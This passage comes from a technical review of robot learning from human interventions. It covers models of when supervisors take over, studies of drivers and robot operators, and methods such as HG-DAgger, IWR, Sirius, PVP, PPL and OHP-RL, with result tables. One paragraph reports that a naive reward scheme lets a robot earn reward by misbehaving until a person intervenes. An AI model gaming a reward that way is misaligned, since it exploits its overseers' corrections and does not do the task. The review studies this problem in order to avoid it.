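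Even an attentive supervisor may let a known mistake pass. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) describes an automated supervisor that can allow a coding agent's action or step in. Allowing an action means only that there is too little evidence that stepping in would help complete the task. The agent may be making a mistake that it can fix itself.

### Good enough is weaker than best

In the delivery example, the ramp is worth 9 points and going straight over the kerb is worth 4. Suppose the supervisor loses 6 points for the effort of taking the joystick. Steering to the ramp herself is then worth 3, so she lets the robot go straight, although she would much prefer the ramp. She would let the robot carry out any plan worth at least 3 points.

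A supervisor's inaction puts a lower limit on the plan's value. Even a thousand observations of it wouldn't help distinguish a plan worth 4 from one worth 9, because she would leave both alone every time. Takeovers show which plans fall below the limit, and with enough cases on both sides an algorithm can estimate it.

EIL's penalty for good-enough steps has the same property, since it is zero for any cost up to B. But the robot still takes the action with the lowest cost, so when several actions are good enough, their relative costs determine which one it takes. Those relative costs depend on the features, the starting weights and the supervisor's corrections elsewhere. The good-enough constraint doesn't require the better of two acceptable actions to have the lower cost. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) prove that, under certain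 conditions, a common way of training a robot only to avoid interventions amounts to giving every permitted behaviour a reward of zero.

One could object that real people don't have a sharp limit. Under the Boltzmann model, a supervisor with a stop button and β = 1 lets a plan worth 4 continue 98.2% of the time and one worth 9 continue 99.99% of the time. An uninterrupted run then favours the better plan, but it would take about 128 of them to make the odds ten to one. The inference would also depend on how often she mistakenly stops plans she wants to continue, and on those mistakes following the formula.

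### A robot that is safe but slow

Suppose the robot always uses the ramp but moves so slowly that the trip is worth 5 points instead of 9. Taking over is still worth only 3 to the supervisor, so she leaves it alone. EIL labels every step good enough, and those labels don't train the robot to speed up. The model car's score function couldn't have represented a preference for faster driving, because none of its features measured speed.

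People do object to safe but inefficient behaviour when they have a way to say so. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without crossing certain cells. Participants graded each step from −50 to 50. When a dog had already taken a safe detour twice and started on it again, they gave its first step −18.3 on average. With only a stop button, they could not have expressed this mild disapproval without halting a dog that was on its way to the goal.

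If a robot is slow enough, people do step in. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tended to follow stretches in which the robot had stopped making progress, even though its individual actions were about as good as at other times. (The participants' task was to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which partly explains the pattern.)

EIL has trouble representing such a reason, because its good-enough region consists of state-action pairs, with no record of what came before. If the robot waits at the kerb for 30 steps before the supervisor loses patience, EIL might label 27 of them good enough and 3 bad, although the robot was in the same place doing the same thing throughout. If the state included the time since the robot last made progress, the score function could distinguish these steps.

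### A supervisor whose standards rise

MacGlashan and colleagues also showed other participants a dog that had previously run straight through the forbidden cells. When this dog took the safe detour, the same first step received +9.8, compared with −10.8 when a dog had previously taken the shortest safe route. Each participant saw only one of these histories, so the experiment didn't follow anyone's standards over a long period, but it does show that people judge an action partly against what the learner did before.

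One way to model a supervisor's feedback is by the *advantage* of an action, which is its value minus the value of the learner's current policy in that state. Suppose a delivery robot at the kerb can halt, worth 0, go straight across, worth 4, or take the ramp, worth 9. While the robot usually halts, going straight has an advantage of 4. Once it usually takes the ramp, going straight has an advantage of −5. A supervisor who judges by advantage would therefore welcome the crossing early in training and object to it later, even though her preferences about the delivery haven't changed.

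EIL pools old and new data, which is a problem when supervisors change how they intervene. Suppose the supervisor lets the robot go straight over the kerb 40 times in its first week, and in the third week takes over all five times it tries. The data now contains 40 good labels and 5 bad ones for the same behaviour, and a function fitted to all of them will tend to rate the behaviour as good. Giving recent rounds more weight would help, but it would also make less use of older data that is still valid. Spencer and colleagues left this problem to future work.

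Standards can also shift simply because bad cases become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), participants started to see purple dots as blue when blue dots became rare, and innocuous requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare. This happened even when the researchers warned them and paid them to resist. A supervisor who now rarely sees a dangerous crossing might likewise start objecting to clumsy ones, so the number of interventions could stay level while the robot improves.

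Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in visual search, people miss a higher proportion of targets when targets are rare, and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Supervising a robot involves both searching a scene for hazards and judging what the robot does. If interventions become less frequent late in training, the robot may have improved, or the supervisor may be missing more of its mistakes.

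## When and why supervisors decide to take over

An algorithm can learn from the timing of a takeover only if it includes an assumption about when people take over. This assumption is its *intervention rule*, a function that gives the probability that the supervisor intervenes in a given situation. Depending on the rule, the same takeover can be strong evidence about a route or no evidence. Researchers also need intervention rules to simulate supervisors, because experiments with real ones are slow and expensive.

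### A gap in value

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, simulate a supervisor who compares the robot's action with her own. She takes over with high probability, such as 95%, if

Q(s, her action) > Q(s, robot's action) + δ

and with the remaining probability, 5%, if not. Here Q stands for value, so higher is better, unlike in EIL. The margin δ sets how large a mistake she tolerates. With a margin of 2 points, the delivery robot's supervisor would take over 95% of the time when it goes straight over the kerb (worth 4) instead of using the ramp (worth 9).

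The values needn't come from the supervisor's own way of doing the task. She may recognise a bad approach to the ramp even if she is clumsy with the joystick, but her judgement has to be good. In one simulation, a two-legged robot learned to walk from the timing of a weak expert's takeovers. It scored 103 when the expert judged its actions by an accurate value function and 34 when the expert used a poor one.

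Luo and colleagues found a relative margin effective in practice: the supervisor objects when the robot's action is worth less than 97% of hers. They warn that the rule may not fully represent real people. One reason is that it allows repeated small delays. Suppose the robot earns a reward only on arrival, and each step of delay lowers the value of the trip by 1%. Standing still for one step is then within the 3% margin. So is standing still at every later step, because the rule uses the value each action would have if the robot behaved well from then on. The robot could stand still indefinitely without crossing the margin, and only the 5% of random takeovers would end the wait.

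### Expectation and effort

The value-gap rule also assumes that the supervisor knows what the robot is about to do. In *MILE*, she decides before seeing the robot's action, so she compares her own action with the one she expects from the robot. She also weighs the effort of stepping in.

The paper's example is a household robot moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop. Someone watching will probably intervene, because she expects the robot to knock the jar off. If the jar is plastic she is less likely to bother, because a fall would do less damage. If a is the action she would take herself, she intervenes with probability

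Φ(Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a′) − c)

The average is over the actions a′ that she thinks the robot might take, and c represents her effort. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability (−1 becomes 16%, 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 84%). Statisticians call this a *probit* model.

Suppose that leaving the jar alone is worth 0 points, knocking it off is worth −5 if it is glass and −1 if it is plastic, and the effort of stepping in is worth −2. A person who is sure the robot will hit the jar intervenes 99.9% of the time for glass and 16% of the time for plastic. If she thinks the robot has only a one-in-five chance of hitting the glass jar, the expected loss is also 1 point, so she again intervenes 16% of the time. Her inaction might therefore mean that she doesn't mind the outcome or that she doesn't expect it.

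The full model averages this probability over the actions she might take herself, which she chooses according to the Boltzmann model. Under that model, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. The algorithm can therefore replace the unknown values with probabilities, and it needs only the policy she would follow and the policy she believes the robot follows, which is her *mental model* of the robot.

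The robot knows neither policy at first, so training fits a neural network to each. For continuous actions, the loss has two parts with equal weight:

- The intervention loss compares the predicted probability of a takeover at each step with whether she took over. It adjusts both networks.
- The policy loss penalises the policy network for giving her recorded actions a low probability. It adjusts only that network.

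Steps where the supervisor doesn't intervene affect training through the first part. If she left the robot alone, training favours a policy under which the behaviour she expected from it was nearly as good as her own. After training, the robot acts on the policy network and no longer needs the mental model.

A takeover's timing alone can't separate the two networks, because a change in what the supervisor wants and a change in what she expects can have the same effect on the probability of a takeover. The recorded corrections help separate them, and so does training the mental model in advance. Before the real-robot experiments, the researchers showed people three runs of the initial policy and trained the mental model on the same runs.

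In four simulated tasks, *MILE* had the best result or tied for best after a single round of 15 episodes. But the simulated supervisors followed MILE's own intervention rule, which gave it the same kind of advantage that EIL had in simulation. A test with a real robot arm and a human supervisor is more convincing. The arm had to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole, which its initial policy couldn't do. After four rounds of three runs each, it succeeded 80% of the time, while the competing methods made little progress.

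Ten participants then supervised the arm and intervened about 30–40% of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a weak baseline that always predicts no takeover, and better than an ordinary neural network trained on the few runs from the earlier rounds. The result suggests that the model's structure helps when data is scarce, but people might still decide in some other way.

The researchers also did not measure anyone's effort. In the simulations, they tuned c to keep takeovers below 30% of the data. Its value ranged from 3 in one task to 150 in another, partly because the tasks have different value scales. If c were fitted to people in this way, it would reflect anything that makes takeovers rare, including inattention and curiosity about whether the robot will recover.

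### Stalled progress

*MILE* lists as a limitation that its rule considers only the current state, whereas people may wait to see how a problem develops. The study by Teegavarapu and colleagues provides evidence that people do wait, since takeovers tended to follow stalled progress. Its eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, each supervised three tasks, for 24 runs in total.

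For each task, the researchers trained a reference policy and used its value function to score the recordings. A score that compared the robot's action with the best available action barely distinguished takeovers from other moments. Progress, measured as the change in the value of the robot's state over the preceding steps, distinguished them better. It was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and task.

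The resulting *progress rule* gives a higher probability of takeover if

V(s now) − V(s k steps ago) < δ

where V is the value of a state. The best fit had a window k of 9 steps and a threshold δ of −0.158, with a takeover probability of 60% below the threshold and 38% above it. Because the threshold is negative, the fitted rule responds to a robot that has lost ground, and not to one that has merely stopped. The two probabilities are also fairly close. Under this rule, a single takeover raises the odds that the robot was losing ground by a factor of only 1.6.

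Lack of progress was the best predictor of interventions on data held back from the fitting. The rule based on it predicted 61% of interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. The rule based on the value of single actions predicted 45%, with 11% of its predictions correct. Guessing at random, as often as the humans intervened, scored 8% on both measures.

The researchers also tested whether simulated supervisors could stand in for people when comparing learning algorithms. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by their final success rates. Simulated supervisors produced the same ranking when they followed the progress rule, but not when they followed the action-value rule.

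Six algorithms can be ordered in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be pure luck. The match is still fragile, because each algorithm's place depends on eight human-supervised runs, and with four other people, two algorithms with similar success rates could easily have switched places. The two tasks were also among the three used to study when people intervene, so the match doesn't show that the rule works for new tasks. The comparison did not include *MILE*'s rule.

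Action value predicted takeovers poorly partly because of how the researchers measured it. Their score assumes perfect behaviour after the action being judged, so one wasted step hardly affects it. A supervisor who has watched a robot fumble for ten seconds probably expects more fumbling, and may be comparing that whole future with what she could do herself. The results are therefore evidence against rules that judge actions one at a time, but supervisors could still be comparing likely futures. To test this, researchers would need to estimate the value of letting the robot continue with its own flawed policy.

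*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support. In the study, 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring tunnels, with one chance per tunnel to send it to a new waypoint. Novices cited stalling, nearby obstacles and return visits to places it had already explored as reasons to intervene. But the researchers had designed each tunnel so that the robot would run into trouble and stop making progress, so the lack of progress was the obvious thing to react to.

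In one study, the 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced users, who gave the robot more time to solve the problem itself. A supervisor might therefore take over early because she doesn't know what the robot can recover from, even if her standards are no stricter than anyone else's. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the statistical test treated all 108 interventions as independent although each person had made four.

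### One takeover, different conclusions

Suppose the delivery robot stands at the kerb for nine steps and then starts to roll straight across. The supervisor takes the joystick and steers the robot to the ramp, which is worth 9 points to her. The algorithm assigns equal probability to three values she might place on crossing at the kerb: 9, as good as the ramp; 4, worse but tolerable; or −8, harmful.

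Under the value-gap rule with a margin of 2, she would take over with a probability of 5% if crossing is worth 9, and 95% in the other two cases. Under the probit rule, suppose she expects the robot to cross and the joystick costs her 6 points of effort. The probabilities are then almost 0, 16% and almost 100%. Under a progress rule that counts nine steps without progress as a stall, the probability is 60% whatever crossing is worth. Bayes' rule turns these figures into quite different beliefs:

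| Rule | Crossing is as good as the ramp | Crossing is tolerable | Crossing is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Value gap | 3% | 49% | 49% |
| Probit, effort of 6 | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| Probit, no effort | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Probit, effort of 6, but she expects more waiting | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Progress | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Under the value-gap rule, the algorithm infers that the supervisor dislikes the crossing but can't estimate how much. Under the probit rule with an effort of 6, harm is the likely explanation, because she would seldom go to so much trouble over a difference of 5 points. Under the progress rule, the explanation is that she lost patience, so the robot should hesitate less, perhaps by crossing the kerb sooner. That change would be a mistake if she objected to the kerb.

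The probit rule can also lead to the same conclusion as the progress rule. If she expected the robot to keep waiting, which is worth 0, she would almost certainly take over whatever she thought of the crossing. All these figures are based only on the fact that she took over at that moment. Her choice of the ramp is further evidence, but it doesn't show which rule she was following.

### Higher standards for better robots

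Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* that people were quicker to correct a robot they trusted, although the researchers had predicted they would be slower. The finding also runs against the probit rule, under which a supervisor who trusts the robot should take over less often because she expects its actions to be nearly as good as her own.

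Sixty participants each watched a robot arm try to put 64 shapes into holes of the matching colour, and could push the arm elsewhere if they thought it was making a mistake. Left alone, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. Its movements were direct, exaggerated to reveal the target early (which the researchers call *legible*), or misleading about the target.

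When the movements were direct, people corrected the competent robot after 13.5 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.3 seconds. The difference was similar for legible movements, but the researchers reported none for misleading ones. Competence also affected the mistakes people made:

| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures people did not correct | 3% | 11% |
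| Successes people corrected needlessly | 10% | 2% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and step in at the first sign of a mistake, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Fatigue probably doesn't explain the difference, even though the incompetent robot needed three times as many corrections, because people missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second.

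If this explanation is right, supervisors use their expectations as a standard as well as a forecast. The probit rule could account for this by letting c fall as the robot improves, but c would then no longer represent effort alone. An algorithm that kept c fixed might infer from the extra takeovers that a good robot was getting worse.

Competence also changes what a lack of correction means. The error rates in the table and the robots' success rates together imply that an uncorrected attempt would fail about 1% of the time for the competent robot and 26% for the incompetent one. Wang and colleagues instead report 7% and 4%, and advise treating a lack of correction as a less reliable endorsement when the robot is competent. Their two figures are hard to reconcile with their other results, so the advice looks doubtful.

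Legible movements did not make people significantly better at predicting failures, but with ten participants in each combination of competence and movement, the study could have missed a modest effect. The study also found a weak positive correlation between how hard people pushed the arm and how precise their corrections were. This fits the common assumption that people trade accuracy against effort, but doesn't show how much effort deters them from intervening.

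### What drivers object to

A driver can override an automated car with very little effort by pressing a pedal, so even a mild preference can lead to a takeover. In *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked drivers for their reasons. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week in cars that controlled their own speed but not the steering, and recorded a voice note after each intervention. The dataset covers 165 drives and has 3,335 annotations.

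Drivers most often intervened because of personal preference. In one case the car slowed down for a bend and the driver pressed the accelerator to take it faster. Drivers also intervened to correct for mistakes in the map or sensor data, or to handle situations the system wasn't designed for, such as red lights. An intervention at a red light reveals little about how the driver wants the car to drive, because the system requires the driver to intervene there.

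Drivers who intervened more often were less satisfied with the system, and all 17 said they would be happier if they had to intervene less. Thirteen were satisfied with how it drove when they left it alone. This gives some support for treating non-intervention as a sign that the system is driving well enough, at least when people are watching closely and can intervene easily. But the participants already knew the system well, and the researchers had told them to take over whenever they felt the need, so preference may play a smaller part in decisions to take over during ordinary driving.

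Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They removed takeovers for turns, lane changes and stops that the system couldn't handle, along with unclear cases, which left 6,206. An algorithm that treated every takeover in the original dataset as a sign that the driver disliked the system's driving would often have been wrong, because many drivers only wanted to do something like turn or change lanes.

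To study how danger affects takeovers, Wang and Zhou used *looming*, the speed at which a car closes on the vehicle ahead divided by the distance between them. A car closing at 5 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres away has a looming value of 0.10 per second. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of how drivers brake after taking over, then used it to estimate what looming would have been if a human had controlled the car for the previous second.

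Each 0.01 by which actual looming exceeded this estimate raised the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. If a typical driver would have reduced looming to 0.08 in the example, the odds would be about 44% higher. Like the value-gap rule, this compares the car with a human reference, but over a second of driving instead of a single action.

Adding the comparison with a human driver improved the predictions only slightly. The model scored a moment just before a takeover higher than an ordinary moment 75.6% of the time without the comparison and 76.5% with it. Most of the predictive power came from other variables, including looming. Looming is only a stand-in for perceived risk, because the dataset doesn't record what drivers felt. But the result suggests that drivers may take over because a situation looks dangerous, even when the car is handling it much as they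 would.

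## Learning from what the person does after taking over

Some algorithms treat the supervisor's actions during a takeover as demonstrations to copy. Others assume only that each action was better than the one the robot would have taken in the same state.

### Copying the corrections

HG-DAgger, which dates from 2018, is still the standard example of copying. Kelly and colleagues designed it for driving because DAgger can pass control back and forth between person and machine at random. A driver whose steering works only some of the time experiences something like a lag in the controls and may overcorrect. HG-DAgger gives her uninterrupted control instead:

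1. The expert drives, and behavioural cloning produces a first policy.
2. That policy drives until the expert judges that the car has entered an unsafe state.
3. The expert takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control.
4. The algorithm adds the expert's actions during the takeover to the dataset, discards the policy's own driving, and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.
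5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The researchers warn that this was too little driving to establish a difference.

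The algorithm also used the takeovers to estimate when the policy was in a situation it couldn't handle reliably. The policy was a group of neural networks, and the algorithm recorded how much they disagreed each time the expert stepped in. It then set a threshold at the average disagreement over the last quarter of the takeovers. In simulation, cars that started in states where disagreement was above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as cars that started below it.

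### Giving some steps more weight

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* that discarding the robot's own steps can change the policy so much that it starts making different mistakes. They studied tasks with *bottlenecks*, points where only a narrow sequence of movements works, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine. People tend to take over as the robot enters a bottleneck and hand back control afterwards, so their corrections show where the bottleneck is and how to get through it.

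Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) trains a policy to imitate both the robot's steps and the person's, drawing equal numbers of each. If a log contains 900 robot steps and 100 human steps, each human step counts nine times as much as a robot step. The robot's steps keep the new policy close to the old one, so it still reaches the states where the corrections apply.

The researchers tested IWR on a simulated arm that people controlled by moving a smartphone. One person supervised the task of threading a rod through a ring, and three supervised the coffee machine task.

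| Success rate | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| With more full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

In the threading task, keeping the robot's steps without giving corrections extra weight led to a 74.7% success rate, no better than discarding those steps. IWR reached 87.3% even when trained on the data HG-DAgger collected, so its advantage came from the weighting and not from better corrections.

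IWR still trains the policy to copy whatever the robot did just before a takeover, including the mistake that prompted it. Sirius, a system that Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) present in *Robot Learning on the Job*, leaves those steps out. Their operator took about two seconds to react, which is roughly 15 robot actions, so Sirius gives the last 15 actions before each takeover a weight of zero. Corrections get half of the total weight, full demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other steps get the rest. The weight of a single step is the share its class should have, divided by the share it has in the log:

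| Class of step | Share of an example log | Desired share | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Corrections | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot, at other times | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

Sirius gives the 15 actions a weight of zero, so the policy doesn't learn from them, whereas EIL trains the policy to avoid the actions in its bad segments. Sirius therefore does less harm if some of the 15 actions were fine, because discarding a good action only loses a little data, while penalising it teaches the robot to avoid it.

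Liu and colleagues report that Sirius beat the best competing methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on a real arm, which inserted gears and packed coffee pods. Success fell when they gave the steps before a takeover the same weight as other robot steps. It also fell when corrections had much more than half the total weight, probably because the training data became less varied. Each task had only one operator, whose reaction time and tolerance for risk may have suited these settings.

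HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius now serve mostly as baselines. Several successors try to reduce how much people have to watch the robots. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024) extends Sirius to many tasks and adds a monitor that predicts when something is going wrong. *ARMADA* (2025) detects failures automatically so that one person can look after several robots. Over three rounds its intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, but it started from a higher rate and so had more room to improve. Other researchers have tried to get more information from each takeover.

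### The better of two actions

While the supervisor steers, a computer can keep calculating what the policy would have done. Each step of the takeover then supplies two actions for the same state, hers and the robot's. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), which Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, trains a value function, Q, to give her action +1 and the robot's action −1. The penalty for getting these labels wrong is

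(Q(s, her action) − 1)² + (Q(s, robot's action) + 1)²

If the two actions are identical, the labels cancel out and the penalty is smallest at Q = 0.

Steps without a takeover have no label, so PVP spreads values to them by *temporal-difference learning*. This moves the value of each action towards γ times the highest value available in the next state, where γ is a little below 1. If γ is 0.9 and the best action in the next state is worth 1, the current action gets a value of about 0.9, and the action before it gets about 0.81.

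In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler method, giving the person's actions a reward of +1 and the robot's a reward of −1, and the policy learned nothing useful. The robot's proposed action was never carried out, so the algorithm doesn't know which state would have followed and can't use the negative reward in temporal-difference learning. Only the +1 remains, and the robot can earn it by misbehaving until someone takes over.

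PVP only partly avoids this problem. The robot's last action before a takeover leads to a state where the supervisor demonstrates an action worth +1, so temporal-difference learning moves the value of the robot's action towards 0.9, even if that action was the mistake that made her take over. PVP instead assigns the −1 to what the robot proposes after she has taken over.

In a driving simulator with real human supervisors, PVP succeeded on 86% of test runs after 40,000 steps of training, about 14,600 of them under human control. IWR reached 47% and HG-DAgger 5%, although both used more than twice as much human driving. Without temporal-difference learning, PVP succeeded on only 22%. In a second simulator, the figures were 73% for PVP, 60% for IWR and 47% for HG-DAgger. Peng and colleagues report the spread across repeated runs for PVP but not for the other two, so the sizes of the gaps are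 uncertain.

In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) added a behavioural cloning loss to PVP and used it on a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot. The two tasks were moving forward without hitting anything and following a person. Training took no more than 15 minutes and used no reward function or earlier demonstrations.

### Extending a correction into the predicted future

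A careful supervisor takes over before the robot reaches danger, so her corrections cover mostly safe states and the robot learns little about the dangerous ones it was heading for. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, October 2025) uses predictions to fill this gap. Its driving simulator displays where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its proposed action. If the path looks bad, the supervisor takes over. The method, Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), then assumes that her action would also have been better than the car's in each of the first L predicted states.

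For each of these states, the training loss is

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s, a⁺ is her action and a⁻ is the robot's. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. The loss is low when the policy gives her action a much higher probability than the robot's. A second loss trains the policy to copy her actions in the states where she actually took them.

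The length L matters because both actions come from the moment of the takeover. Suppose the supervisor turns the delivery robot towards the ramp when it is a metre from the kerb. A few tenths of a second later, turning would probably still be better than going straight. Once the front wheels are over the edge, turning might tip the robot over, and she would reverse instead. If L is too large, PPL labels the turn as better there too, but if L is too small, the pairs don't reach the dangerous states.

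Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap in performance between the person and the trained policy is at most of the order of

√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist

The term δ_pref measures how wrong the assumed preferences are, and it grows with L. The term δ_dist measures how much the states in the pairs differ from those the policy visits, and it shrinks as L grows. The remaining term, ε, is the error left after training. In the driving experiments, the success rate peaked at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds ahead. With L between 3 and 5, PPL did better after 10,000 steps than PVP did after 15,000. The researchers used L = 6 for a simulated arm that had to place a metal ring over a peg, so L has to be tuned for each task.

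After 10,000 steps of driving with human supervisors, PPL reached 76% success, compared with 46% for PVP, 23% for IWR and 1% for EIL. The humans drove for 2,900 steps with PPL and 4,900 with PVP. In separate runs with a simulated expert, PPL reached 81%, but only 42% without the pairs and 38% when a random action replaced the robot's rejected one. The robot's rejected action was therefore useful information. All these experiments took place in simulation.

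### Predictions the robot never carried out

With a method called PHIL, researchers don't have to guess what the person would have done in an imagined state. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator of a real robot arm a headset that draws the gripper's predicted path for the next 1.5 seconds in the space around it. The operator holds a trigger to take over before the arm makes a mistake.

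While the person steers, the policy makes a new prediction every half second from the arm's current position. If she looks at the new path and keeps control, PHIL treats the prediction as rejected and pairs it with the arm's actual motion over the next 1.5 seconds, so both start from the same real state. When she lets go of the trigger, PHIL treats the latest prediction as accepted and does not pair it. A three-second takeover yields about five pairs.

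This reading of her behaviour is plausible but not certain, because she might hold the trigger for another second to finish grasping a carrot even after the policy's prediction has become good.

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on picking up a banana, folding a towel, putting a carrot in a pot and putting a lemon in a drawer. With five episodes of corrections, average success was 70.3% for PHIL and 44.0% for HG-DAgger. With a larger pretrained policy on three of the tasks, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. In these comparisons, however, PHIL learned from corrections that operators made with the headset preview, and HG-DAgger from corrections made without it. A further experiment separated the two differences. These are the average success rates over the four tasks, with the fewest initial demonstrations:

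| Corrections used for training | HG-DAgger | PHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| With the preview | 40% | 54% |
| A mixture of both | 52% | 12% |

PHIL's pairs helped only when all the corrections came from operators who could see the preview. With ordinary corrections, copying worked slightly better, and with the mixture PHIL did far worse, for reasons the paper doesn't explain. HG-DAgger with mixed data came within two points of PHIL's best result. Each average comes from 100 trials, so small gaps could be chance, but the drop from 54% to 12% is too large for that.

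Corrections that begin after a mistake include the movements needed to undo it, and policies trained on them often made such movements when nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained on corrections from the preview did this about a tenth as often.

### When the correction is a poor lesson

Suppose the delivery robot is rolling towards the kerb in the rain, where going straight is worth −8. The supervisor notices late and pulls the joystick back to halt the robot. Halting is worth 0, and taking the ramp would have been worth 9. She had no time to think of the ramp, so a policy that copies her learns to halt at kerbs instead of taking it.

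Emergency braking is a poor example to learn driving from. It may be the best action available at that moment, but a good driver would have slowed down earlier and not needed to brake so hard.

Her correction is still accurate as a comparison between the two actions, because halting was better than going straight. But PVP assigns halting +1, its highest label, and PPL trains the policy to copy the halt as well as to prefer it, so the objection to HG-DAgger applies to both. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP assumes the person always demonstrates the desired action and that poor demonstrations damage learning. Cai and colleagues list a similar assumption among PPL's limitations.

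OHP-RL, published in May 2026, reduces the influence of doubtful corrections. The robot in Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), *OHP-RL*, also receives a reward of 1 for completing the task, and learns a value function from it. A *gate* then sets how strongly each pair affects the policy. In states where someone intervened, the gate's target is

σ(Q(s, her action) − Q(s, policy's current action))

If the two actions have equal value, the target is 0.5. It rises to 0.62 if the person's action is worth half a point more and falls to 0.38 if it is worth half a point less. A poor correction therefore still has some influence, but less than a good one. In states without interventions, training pushes the gate towards zero.

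The researchers compared methods on a real arm that had to press a bell from above, push a ball and move a bag of sand. SILRI, another reinforcement learning method, trains a separate policy to imitate the corrections and keeps the main policy close to the imitating one.

| Success without human help | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| PVP, modified to use the reward | 100% | 32% | 34% |
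| SILRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

Mo and colleagues then had operators move the arm away from danger, but not towards a state that would help it finish the task. On the sandbag task, SILRI's success rate dropped from 66% to 30%, and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. This result comes from only one task, but it supports the idea that a policy loses less from such corrections when it treats them as preferences than when it imitates them. OHP-RL also depends heavily on its reward. Without reinforcement learning from that reward, it succeeded on the bell task only 34% of the time.

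A correction can also be worse than what the robot was doing. *ROVE* (June 2026), by researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities, is about humanoid robots with dexterous hands. The operator wears a motion-capture system and has to match the robot's posture before taking over. Even skilled operators hesitate at first, pull the hands back or need time to adapt. HG-DAgger trained its policy to imitate all of this behavior, and on both test tasks that policy did worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations.

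ROVE divides each episode into the robot's own attempt, the operator's *adaptation* and the *recovery*, which begins once the operator is making steady progress. Each step has a reward of −1, and the end of the adaptation carries a penalty of −500. Everything that leads up to that point therefore gets a low value, including the operator's first movements. The value function also gives extra weight to the better outcomes in the data, so that clumsy recoveries don't lower its estimate of what is possible from a given state. The policy trains on all the actions, each labelled to show whether it was among the 30% that most improved the expected outcome. When the robot runs, the software steers it towards actions with the favourable label.

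Over three rounds, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% for erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% for putting bread in a toaster. The evidence for excluding the adaptation is weaker. With other settings equal, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover lowered the whiteboard success rate from 65% to 50%, a difference of three trials out of 20.

Sirius discards the robot's last two seconds before a takeover, and ROVE gives low value to the operator's first movements after it. An algorithm that did both would learn from neither the robot's mistake nor the operator's fumbling, but it would have less data from the moment of danger.

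### Actions neither of them took

A pair ranks two actions in one state. If the supervisor steered to the ramp when the robot would have gone straight, the pair ranks the ramp above going straight but doesn't show how much better it was. It also doesn't show how good other actions are, so reversing could have a value of −20 or +20.

This can cause trouble in training. Suppose that at the kerb a policy goes straight 50% of the time, turns into a hedge 30% of the time, and steers to the ramp or halts 10% of the time each. With β at 1, PPL's preference loss for ramp over straight is 1.79. If training cuts going straight to 1% and moves the other 49 points to the hedge, the robot drives into the hedge 79% of the time, but the loss drops to 0.10 because it depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of ramp and straight.

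PPL's cloning loss counters this by raising the probability of the ramp itself. When Cai and colleagues removed that loss, success fell from 81% to 4%. This is what one would expect if the policy had moved towards actions outside the pairs, but they didn't check whether it had.

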